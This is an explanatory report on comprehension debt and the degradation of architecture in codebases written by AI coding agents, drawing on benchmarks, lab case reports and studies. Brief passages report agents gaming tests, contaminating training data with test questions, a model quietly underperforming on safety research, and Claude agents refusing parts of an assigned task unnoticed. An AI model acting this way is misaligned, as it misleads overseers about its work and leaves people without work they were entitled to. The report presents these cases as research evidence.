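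Other explanations are possible. AI tools tend to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines, though this can't easily explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Some of the new work may be in experiments that nobody plans to release. The release figures also exclude most developers, because those developers had made no releases in the weeks before adoption.

A team that doesn't understand its code could also take longer to release it, for example if nobody can work out why a test fails. But a team that takes the time to understand its code before releasing it would be slow too. The gap between commits and releases could therefore come from teams building up comprehension debt or from teams working to avoid it.

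Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can ease bottlenecks unless technical or institutional knowledge defines the process. For example, if a release is waiting because only one person knows why the theater treats school groups differently, faster coding will not help until somebody else learns the reason.

### The missing measurement

Comprehension debt depends on how much there is to learn about a program, which its size and complexity affect, and on how much of this people know and will need. The 41.6% rise in complexity after repositories adopted Cursor is therefore not enough to determine how much their developers' debt grew. The debt may barely have grown if developers studied the new code closely, or may have grown by much more than the complexity if they stopped reading it.

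Researchers could fill the gap by running Gorman's prediction exercise in the repositories they already study, and repeating it as some projects adopt agents and similar ones don't. Teams could use complexity as a rough warning sign of comprehension debt if understanding fell most where complexity rose most. If the two were unrelated, even a very large repository dataset would be little help in judging whether anyone could still explain the code.

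## How a program's architecture degrades when coding agents extend it

Researchers can know how complex a whole repository is without knowing where the complexity has gathered or whether the program still follows its design. Both affect how much a person has to learn before making a change. A program's architecture is its overall design: the main parts, how they connect, and rules about what each part may do. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, also counted the reasons for the design as part of the architecture. Suppose the theater's ticket program has a rule that only the pricing module may calculate a price. A developer who knows the rule can ignore the rest of the program when the theater changes its discounts.

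### Erosion and drift

Architecture erosion, in Perry and Wolf's sense, happens when a change violates the principles of the design. For example, if the design requires the pricing module to calculate all prices, an agent asked to show school discounts on the booking page would violate it by calculating them there. Drift happens when people add code without paying attention to the architecture, which makes the design less clear without breaking its rules. The pricing module might gain a separate function for every promotion, each working slightly differently, until nobody can easily see how the program sets a price. Drift also makes erosion more likely, because people can't follow a design they no longer recognize. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) notes that later writers often use "erosion" for any gap between the intended and the implemented architecture.

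Programs degraded in these ways long before AI. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change, observed that a program in use has to keep changing, and that it grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent this. Writers often omit that condition. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, summarizes Lehman as showing that complexity inevitably grows. Under his full statement, whether complexity grows depends on how much cleanup accompanies the new features, and a team that uses agents has to decide who will do that cleanup.

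### Why agents tend to patch

Since an agent has no memory of earlier sessions and reads only the files that look relevant to its task, it may never open the file that contains the rule about prices. The person who assigned the task then judges the result mainly by whether the new feature works. The quickest way to make it work is often to add a condition to a function that already does something similar. Each such change looks reasonable in review, but together they can leave one function handling 50 special cases.

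Programmers in a hurry do this too. But someone who has made the last ten changes to a function will probably notice that it is becoming too complicated, whereas an agent's new session starts from the current code.

*Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two vibe-coded systems, describes a similar pattern. Vague prompts often produced code that was correct locally but structurally incomplete. The developers had to audit and enforce some boundaries by hand, including those that separate one customer's data from another's. Written rules can help, but Ghimire and Damian found that some of the architectural rules in agents' context files are untrue from the start.

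### Design decisions that nobody reviews

Agents also make many of the first architectural decisions. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecture Without Architects* that someone who asks for a to-do app with a login gets a framework, a database and a login system all at once. A team might have discussed each of these for days. The agent picks them within seconds and leaves no record of its reasons.

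Konrad and colleagues surveyed six tools and identified five ways architectural decisions get made. Different models structure code differently, so the choice of model affects the program's design. When an agent splits a job between several sub-agents, the split helps determine the program's modules. If the team has set no rules, the agent defaults to what was common in its training data. Templates, and agents that generate whole projects, make many architectural decisions at once. Finally, how the tool itself connects to other services determines how the new program connects to them.

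As an illustration, the researchers had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first asked for a bot that answers product questions from a list, and produced 141 lines in two files. The second asked for replies in a fixed data format, and produced 472 lines in four files. The third asked for a bot with tools for searching, looking up accounts and handing over to a person, and produced 827 lines in six files, including a small database.

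The demonstration is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the prompts asked for different abilities and more capable programs need more code. The researchers also ran each prompt only once. As a better test, they propose giving several agents the same specification and comparing the architectures. If the architectures differed, the choice of agent would itself be a decision worth reviewing.

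The missing record adds to comprehension debt even if the agent chose well. A developer who finds the database three years later may spend a day looking for the reason it was chosen, when the agent had only picked the one it usually picks.

### A benchmark for code that agents keep extending

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and check the result, so they can't show what happens to a program over many changes. *SlopCodeBench*, which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues first released in March 2026, has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. It tests 15 models on 36 problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only its earlier code and a new specification. The specification describes what the program must do and leaves its internal structure to the agent, which never sees the tests.

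One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function at the first stage will have to undo or work around them later.

To measure how the code changes, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

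mass = complexity × √lines

The structural erosion score is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The following example calculates it for a ticket program with three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a ticket | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Find a seat | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Calculate a price | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

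Only the price function has a complexity above 10, so the score is 120 ÷ 166, or 0.72. If agents keep adding promotions to it until its complexity is 20 and it has 144 lines, its mass doubles to 240 and the score rises to 240 ÷ 286, or 0.84.

The score is easy to compute, but it can change in misleading ways. Deleting the ticket-printing function from the original program would raise the score from 0.72 to 0.80, although the remaining code would be no worse. Splitting the enlarged price function into three, with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, would lower the score from 0.84 to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions. A reader would have three manageable functions instead of one long one, but would have to work out how they fit together.

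The name is also misleading. The score doesn't measure architecture erosion as Perry and Wolf defined it, because it doesn't account for what anyone intended. Giving the booking page its own short, simple function for calculating the school discount breaks the theater's rule but slightly lowers the program's score.

### From complexity 13 to 92

The score rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Between the first and last stages, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

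In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program whose main function started at 38 lines with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had grown nearly eighteenfold. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last used a handwritten loop with two branches for each of seven options, one for values given after a space (`--role admin`) and one for values given after an equals sign (`--role=admin`). The agent never moved the repeated pattern into a function. A reader might soon guess that the 14 branches do the same thing, but would have to read all of them to be sure.

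No agent solved any of the 36 problems completely. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because a mistake at the second stage can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages without the tests carried over from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate on tests of only the main features in each specification, at 67.3%.

Across all models, the pass rate for the main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, and the cost per stage more than doubled. This may be because the later stages were harder, rather than because the code had degraded. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between the erosion score and success at the next stage (−0.02), and only a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).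 The erosion score measures a real change in the code, but it is poor evidence that the change hindered agents much.

GPT 5.5 still led Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in June 2026, with a pass rate of 14.29%, one stage fewer than in the paper. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so the low pass rates are probably out of date. It is less clear that newer models write better-structured code. OpenAI's structure scores fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but Anthropic's rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

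### Compared with code from real projects

Orlanski and colleagues also calculated the score for 473 open-source Python repositories. The average was 0.34, half the agents' average of 0.68, and it hardly differed between hobby projects and famous ones. The score rose over time in 53% of the repositories with enough history to measure, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. It also rose about five times as much per stage in the agents' programs as it did per sampled commit in the repositories.

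The factor of five is only a rough guide, because it compares different kinds of change. A stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, whereas two sampled commits in a repository might be a week or a year apart and change little in a program of 100,000 lines. In a small program, one large function can also make up most of the mass. Nobody asked human programmers to solve the same 36 problems, so we don't know how their solutions would have scored. The result still fits the rise in complexity that researchers have measured in real repositories after AI tools arrived.

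### What better prompts changed

The agents in the main test received almost no instructions about code quality, so Orlanski and colleagues tried prompting them to keep the code clean, group related functions, and avoid oversized functions and long chains of conditions.

| Model | Erosion score, plain prompt | Erosion score, quality prompt | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, quality prompt |
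|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

These are large improvements. With the quality prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 scored below the average human repository, so agent-written code doesn't inevitably score high. The prompt made each stage 11% to 25% more expensive, and GPT 5.5 passed 11 fewer stages. Another prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, changed the score less and also reduced the number of stages passed.

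With either prompt, the code started out better but generally still degraded at about the same rate as the stages went on. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the quality prompt, whose code improved between the first and last stages.

The quality prompt may explain part of this. After the first stage, its instructions were to focus only on adding the new features, so an agent that obeyed would write its new functions neatly and leave the old ones alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a team regularly had an agent spend a session reorganizing existing code, which is the kind of work Lehman's condition refers to.

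### Agents maintaining existing projects

Chen and colleagues tested agents on programs that people had already built. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task uses two versions of the same program, an average of 233 days apart. The agents start from the older version and try to make it pass the newer version's tests. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. They can repeat this up to 20 times.

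The scoring rewards steady progress. Suppose the old version passes 50 tests and the new one passes 100. If 80 tests pass after a round, the agents have closed 60% of the gap and score 0.6. If only 40 pass, they have broken a fifth of what used to work and score −0.2. The final score, called EvoScore, averages the scores from all rounds and can give more weight to later ones, where the effects of poor early decisions should show up.

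Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, and the gains were especially large for models released in 2026. But most of the 20 models tested got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with code written by the projects' own developers, on tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines went into improving the structure. Some probably did, but over 233 days developers also make changes unrelated to the tests.

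The benchmark's rules may have made the agents look worse. The coding agent could not run tests, although an agent in ordinary use normally would and could catch many of these failures that way. It was also told to make only the changes each requirement needed, which rules out most cleanup, as does the quality prompt in the other benchmark. Both benchmarks are good evidence of what happens when agents only add features, but they don't show how well agents can maintain a design when that is their job.

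### Sixty changes to two architectures

An architecture might also make some kinds of degradation harder. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested this by having Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a veterinary clinic's program. Every change added or revised a rule for registering a pet owner, such as how to check a phone number. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, in which a new rule typically becomes a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, in which a new rule becomes its own small function that a configuration file connects to the rest of the program.

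The agent started each change in a new session. In the first of five conditions, it received only the change request. In the others, it also had a request for well-structured code, an automatic check that could require a rework, the formula for a structural quality score to aim for, or comments from a second AI agent that reviewed each change. With ten runs for every combination, the experiment produced 6,000 implementations.

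Total complexity was similar across the ten combinations of architecture and condition, with four measures varying by between 7% and 20%. But the complexity was distributed differently. In Spring, 34% of changes landed in a single file when the agent had no extra instructions, and giving it the formula reduced this to 12%. In OfficeFloor, the figure was 11% without extra instructions, and only the AI reviewer clearly raised it, to 15%.

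Sagenschneider also calculated the structural erosion score from the earlier benchmark. Without extra instructions, it was 0.09 for Spring and 0.13 for OfficeFloor, a difference that could be due to chance. But 62% of Spring's mass in complex functions was in the one class that the agent had to edit for every new rule, compared with none of OfficeFloor's. The score counts a complicated but isolated phone-number check the same as a complicated function that everybody has to work on, although the second is much more likely to hinder developers.

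Both scores are far below the 0.68 that agents averaged on programs they had written from scratch. Starting from an orderly program may help agents keep it orderly. But the experiments also differed in language, model and task, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### The concentrated code was easier to work with

Spreading complexity out is supposed to make a program easier to understand and change. Sagenschneider tested understanding by giving the finished program to a new AI agent and asking it to list the rules. The table includes the Spring runs with the formula, where changes were spread almost as evenly as in OfficeFloor.

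| Result over the last 12 changes | Spring, no extra instructions | Spring, with the formula | OfficeFloor, no extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes landing in one file | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Rules a new agent could recover | 64% | 69% | 60% |
| Cost per change | $1.64 | $1.51 | $1.90 |
| Time per change | 219 s | 257 s | 295 s |

Across all five conditions, agents recovered 3.7 percentage points more of the rules from Spring, and each change cost $0.15 less and took 48 seconds less. Each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance. Sagenschneider suggests that an agent can read 60 rules in one file in a single pass but has to piece them together when they are spread across many small functions. Sagenschneider adds that the test may be a weak one.

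The middle column casts doubt on the first explanation. When the Spring code was spread out, the new agent recovered more rules, and changes became cheaper but slower. Familiarity with the framework may be a better explanation. Sagenschneider notes that models' training data contains a great deal of Spring code and very little OfficeFloor code. The reader was also an AI agent, and a person who has to keep 20 small functions in mind might find the difference larger, smaller or reversed.

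Sagenschneider created and maintains OfficeFloor and is considering a future project based on it. The finding that OfficeFloor keeps complexity spread out therefore needs some caution, particularly because the OfficeFloor guide told the agent to write small functions, which may have caused some of the effect. The Spring guide asked only for the usual conventions. Bias is less of a concern for the results on understanding, cost and time, because they go against the author's interest.

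Neither architecture stopped the agent from breaking older rules as it added new ones. In every combination, the agent implemented at least 98% of the last 12 rules correctly when it added them, but the program passed all the tests for the rules so far at only 3% to 33% of these steps. Leaving out two ambiguous tests changed little. As a side effect, the formula raised the number of classes that Spring runs automatically, without a visible call in the code, from 3 to about 11. Anyone who reads the program from the top can easily miss a rule hidden in such a class.

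### When erosion adds to comprehension debt

A program's architecture saves people from having to read all its code. As long as only the pricing module calculates prices, Ben can find out what a school group pays by reading one file out of, say, 200. Once the booking page calculates its own discount, the price he works out from that file is sometimes wrong, and nothing in the file shows this. Even if he learns about this exception, he has to search the remaining files to find out whether there are others. Two lines that calculate a discount outside the pricing module can therefore add more to what the team needs to learn than a 100-line function inside it.

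Erosion has this effect only if people don't know about it. If Ana put the discount on the booking page deliberately and told her colleagues, the program has eroded but nobody's understanding has fallen behind. The same is true of a main function with a complexity of 92 whose author works on it every week. Other people will need longer to learn it, so the debt could grow quickly if the author leaves.

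Comprehension debt can also build up while the architecture stays intact. If Ana merges an agent's tidy refund module without reading it, the module's erosion score may be zero, but nobody can say why refunds stop 48 hours before a performance. The tidy structure only means she can probably learn the module faster when she has to.

Architectural violations and poor understanding of the architecture often make each other worse. A reviewer who doesn't know that only the pricing module may calculate prices can't object when an agent breaks that rule, and each violation makes the rule harder for the next person to discover. To catch some violations automatically, Konrad and colleagues suggest comparing the connections between parts of the generated code with a list of permitted ones and flagging any violation before it spreads. This works only for rules that somebody has written down, and it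 won't detect drift, which breaks no rule.

Some changes leave people with a false picture of the program without showing up in its structure. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, agents sometimes rewrote a function so that it passed all its tests but handled bad input differently, for example by returning an empty value where the original had reported an error. In 85.9% of the cases they examined in which the next task then failed, the altered behavior was still in the code. The price function, for example, could start returning zero for an unknown ticket type instead of stopping with an error. Its complexity might hardly change and the new behavior would break no architectural rule, but Ben, who remembers the error, would look for the missing money in the wrong place.

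## Case reports from AI laboratories and machine-learning codebases

Researchers who train AI models may get no warning of an error in their code, because it often produces a believable number instead of a failure. A model trained on the wrong data still learns something, and its score may be off by only two points. AI companies now have agents write most of this code, so their reports are an obvious place to look for evidence of comprehension debt.

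### Why errors in research code are hard to see

The programmer of a ticket system knows in advance that a child should pay half price, but a researcher usually doesn't know what result an experiment should give. Tests can check that the experiment's code loads its data and that the score lies between 0 and 100, but not that 67 is the right score. If a new training method does worse than the old one, the idea may be bad or the code may contain a mistake, and the output can look the same in both cases.

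Much of what determines a machine-learning system's behavior also lies outside the ordinary program code. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that only a small fraction of the code in many of these systems does the learning or predicting. Most of the rest collects, converts and moves data. Configuration settings, such as which data to use, can take up more lines than the program itself. They also warned that "changing anything changes everything", because a model learns from all its inputs together. Someone who has read every function may therefore still not know why a model behaves as it does. The paper drew on experience at Google and appeared long before coding agents, so research teams had this problem before they used agents.

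### A leak that passes every test

Suppose a laboratory tests its model on 1,000 math questions that must not appear in the training data. An agent writes the code that keeps them out:

```
test_ids = {q.id for q in test_questions}
training = [q for q in collected if q.id not in test_ids]
```

This drops every training question that has the same ID number as a test question. The agent also writes tests to check that the two sets share no ID numbers, that all 1,000 test questions load, and that the grading works. All of them pass. But a colleague recently added a second collection of training questions that contains 200 of the test questions under different ID numbers, so the model now trains on a fifth of the test set.

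The laboratory uses the exam to choose between two training methods. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Questions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 the model has not seen | 60% | 63% |
| 200 that leaked into training | 95% | 75% |
| Reported score on all 1,000 | 67% | 65.4% |

Method B is better at new questions, but method A gets the higher score because it memorizes more. Neither score looks suspicious, so the laboratory chooses method A.

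Somebody who knew that both collections came from the same website would have suspected an overlap, but that fact is in neither the code nor the tests. The tests also repeat the code's mistaken assumption that a question has only one ID number. *From Vibes to Outages*, a conference talk (Kalache, 2025), lists tests that mirror flawed logic among the problems of AI-assisted development. A person could easily write the same two lines, but a researcher who had assembled the data by hand would have had more chances to notice where it came from.

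In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that take a partly trained language model and train it further to do well on a benchmark. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave very uneven results or contaminated the data, for example by training on test questions, so the researchers used the older Opus 4.6 for their main experiments. They don't report how often the contamination occurred.

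### Agents that run the experiments

Even with clean data, somebody has to notice when an experiment isn't making progress. Lim and colleagues analyzed 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to train a model. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but they changed their basic approach, such as the type of training, in only 74 of the 3,557 cases (2.1%) where one training attempt followed another.

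The researchers then gave an agent a journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent that reviewed its results. The first agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its current approach and none of the 21 for trying a different one. On one programming benchmark, it trained 14 versions in a row with the same method, although it had noted in its journal that progress had stopped. More reasoning didn't change this either. On a set of competition math problems, even the best run used about 14 million additional tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) to solve one more problem, and that gain could have been due to chance. When a person told the agent to switch approaches partway through, the final score was up to 17 points higher than when the agent continued alone.

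A single instruction was enough, but the person giving it had to know what the agent had tried and why it wasn't working. A researcher who had stopped following the experiment would have been less able to give it. The evidence comes from one older model and a few runs per benchmark, and later agents may need less help.

An agent's work can fall short for reasons other than lack of ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Webull, citing an Anthropic report, describes a case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. These company disclosures cover how the agents behaved, not how well staff understood the code. But anyone who relies on an agent's summary would have trouble catching such omissions.

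### How much code Claude writes at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much of this work AI now does. In June 2026, the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). By September, Claude's share of code contributions was over 90%, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

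An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. At 500 lines an hour, a rate invented for illustration, carefully reading that code would take nine hours a day, before any review of colleagues' work. Favaro and Clark predict that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*).

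### What Anthropic's staff said about understanding

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and many described checking Claude's output closely when mistakes would be serious.

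Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, which they said was because they had to clean up its code and work harder to understand code they hadn't written. Others said they were missing out on knowledge they used to pick up by accident. One engineer said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading documents and code that don't help to solve it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so less of this learning happens.

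Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for a related worry, that people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. They also need knowledge of the particular program, which they may lose in the same way. Even a highly skilled researcher could miss the leak in the example without knowing where the second collection came from.

Staff also asked each other fewer questions. One person estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. Claude may give better answers, but a colleague who answers a question also learns what the asker is working on, much as a code reviewer does.

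Some engineers kept up their understanding of the code. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to help them understand existing code. One engineer deliberately used it only in ways that let them fully understand what it was doing, and another sometimes solved problems without it to keep their skills sharp.

The interviews also hint at a risk specific to research. People preferred to delegate work that was easy to check or where quality didn't matter much, and one said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". That is sensible for a script that draws a chart once, but the company may also use a number from a throwaway script to choose the training method it will use for months. In the leak example, the laboratory could keep using the wrong method after deleting the code.

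These are self-reports from people with an interest in the product. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so strong opinions of either kind may be overrepresented. Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, which don't rely on self-reports but measure only how often people stepped in. Between February and August 2025, the longest series of actions without human input in each transcript grew from an average of 10 actions to 21, and the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

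None of these sources tested whether staff could explain or predict what their code did, and no published study seems to have done so inside an AI laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues came closest by counting reviews and comments in AI developers' public repositories, but a company's most important research code is normally private. A laboratory could run such a test by planting a leak like the one above in a copy of its evaluation code and seeing who finds it.

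### A compiler that 16 agents built in two weeks

Two projects show in more detail what people still know about a codebase when agents write all of it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

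Carlini asked for a few design features, such as an internal format that would allow several rounds of optimization, but didn't say how to build them. No agent was in charge, so each chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and wrote a short file to tell the others which task it had taken. Because every session began with no memory of earlier ones, Carlini had the agents keep detailed notes on the state of the project.

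Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. At first, each agent could work on a different failing test, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a source of correct answers. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection.

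If the selection has 100 files, the script can hand half of them back to GCC and try again, leaving one suspect file after about seven steps. Nobody has to understand the compiler to do this. The method misses faults that appear only when two files are combined, so Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs.

The compiler passed 99% of most test suites before progress stalled. New features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. The agents never produced a working version of one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. Their version generated more than 60 kilobytes of code, over the 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems and only partly succeeded. The lack of a person who understood the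 design may have contributed, but the model, Claude Opus 4.6, may also just have reached the limit of its abilities.

Liu and colleagues later counted 3,957 commits by Claude in the compiler's repository. These commits added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks, and Liu and colleagues considered it unlikely that people had thoroughly reviewed AI-generated code added this quickly. The total is much larger than the compiler itself because it includes lines that later commits replaced, so someone who read a file early on might soon have had to reread it.

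An outsider could still understand the design. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found a structure like those taught in university courses, good design documents, and many terms familiar from LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses. Nobody on the project needed to teach him the basic theory, because compiler engineers have shared it for decades. The program was easier to understand than Naur would have expected of one that no person wrote, but this depends on the design being conventional.

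Lattner also found several choices that seemed meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this. He also asked who would maintain such software.

Carlini built this compiler to find the limits of the model, and nobody has to rely on it, so not understanding its code creates little comprehension debt. A company that adopted it for its own products would take on much more. Carlini, who used to look for security holes for a living, was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

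Research code is rarely this easy to check. The compiler had large test suites and a trusted compiler to compare it with, but a researcher trying a new training method has no existing program that gives the right result.

### A product with no handwritten code

OpenAI's experiment was closer to ordinary software development because people used the result every day. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product built by engineers who prompted OpenAI's agent Codex, which wrote all the code, tests and documentation. In five months, a team that grew from three to seven people merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the repository reached roughly a million lines.

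On average, each pull request made the repository about 670 lines longer. The engineers merged 3.5 a day each, so an engineer who wanted to read only their own additions would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day. Human review was optional, and agents did almost all the reviewing. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happened after merging.

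The engineers knew the architecture because they had imposed it. Each part of the product has fixed layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Automatic checks reject any change that breaks these rules and give the agent an error message with instructions for fixing it. Agents also start the product, reproduce bugs in it, and record videos before and after a repair. The engineers therefore knew the product's purpose, rules and visible behavior much better than the code inside each layer.

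Even some structural decisions needed little expertise. When a new version of Codex began waiting less time for slow commands to finish, the team wanted its build system, which assembles the finished program, to run in under a minute. The team replaced the system three times in a week and kept the last one because it was fast enough. Lopopolo admitted having little experience with this kind of project structure. Speed is easy to measure, so the choice was probably safe, but the same approach wouldn't work for a decision whose effects appear only after a year.

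The team also tried to put everything it knew into the repository, where agents could use it. For example, when a missing time limit set off an alarm, Lopopolo had Codex add one and change the written rules to require a time limit on all network calls. This reduces what Storey calls intent debt but does less for the engineers' own understanding. One of the interviewers objected that such a permanent rule may need exceptions nobody thought of.

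Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half, the work was ten times slower than writing the code by hand, because Codex lacked the tools and building blocks it needed. Later, Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The cleanup couldn't keep pace, so the engineers wrote down their main principles and had agents search for violations and propose repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute, which may be enough time to approve a repair but is too little to learn much about the code.

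Lopopolo estimates that the whole project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but there was no comparison team, and OpenAI sells Codex. He writes that the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture of a fully agent-written system will remain over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that such setups can only partly make developers' experience explicit, and that they should direct human attention to where it matters most.

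*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar approach at a company outside the AI laboratories. StrongDM's agents write code from specifications and test scenarios, and no human reviews the code.

### When AI handles the incidents

When a running system fails, someone has to find the cause under time pressure. Alex Palcuie, an engineer who helps keep Claude running, now often asks Claude before looking at the monitoring charts. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, published in August 2026, Palcuie called Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but not yet able to take over the job.

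On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a rise in server errors. It traced them to a fault in image processing, then noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. After finding some 4,000 accounts created in the same period, it concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed a different kind of failure. The servers that run it store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for every new word. If they lose these results, they suddenly have to redo a great deal of work. On the charts, requests double just as errors appear, and each time Claude concluded that more people were using the service and the company should add servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed this case but not similar mistakes elsewhere, and Palcuie thinks a new colleague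 would have believed Claude's explanation.

Palcuie had seen the same failure before and so recognized the real cause. If Claude finds a fault and suggests a repair, an engineer who only approves it may learn little that would help next time. Senior staff also have less motivation to fix the underlying problem, since it no longer wakes them at night.

In an invented example, six engineers lead 60 incidents a year, or ten each. If AI takes over the 54 routine ones, each engineer leads only one a year, and it is always a hard one. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a discussion about AI and incident response, calls this the "leftover principle". Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week may spot an oddity that someone who hasn't touched it for months would miss.

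In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise automated industrial plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, which later supervisors couldn't be expected to have. A talk on InfoQ applies her warning to software. Palcuie learned Anthropic's systems through three months of on-call duty, and newer colleagues may get less of that practice.

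During an incident, engineers often look up who wrote the broken code and ask that person for help. Sylvain Kalache, who works at the incident-response company Rootly, points out in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026) that that person may now have only prompted an AI to write it.

These sources offer arguments and anecdotes, and none tests whether engineers get worse at handling rare failures when AI handles the routine ones. AI also helps people who know little about a system. One of Palcuie's colleagues, who was two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, gave Claude the logs from a crash. Claude found the faulty line before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs.

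## Does human understanding still matter if AI maintains and regenerates the code?

Palcuie's colleague could find the cause of a crash without knowing the servers well, because Claude did the searching. If AI could do all the work that now requires a team to understand its program, the comprehension debt would disappear, because nobody would need the missing knowledge.

Some teams already work as if people don't need to understand the code. Nobody at StrongDM reviews the agents' code, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made human review optional. According to Wheeler, who disagrees with them, companies that sell tools for generating code from specifications conclude that software is now cheap to rebuild as well as to produce.

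### Nobody reads what a compiler produces

Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers now generate them, hardly any programmer reads them, and few people worry that most programmers couldn't write them. Those who expect human understanding of code to become less important often see coding agents as the next step. In their view, developers will maintain a description of what a program should do, and the Python or Java that an agent generates from it will get as little human attention as machine instructions do now.

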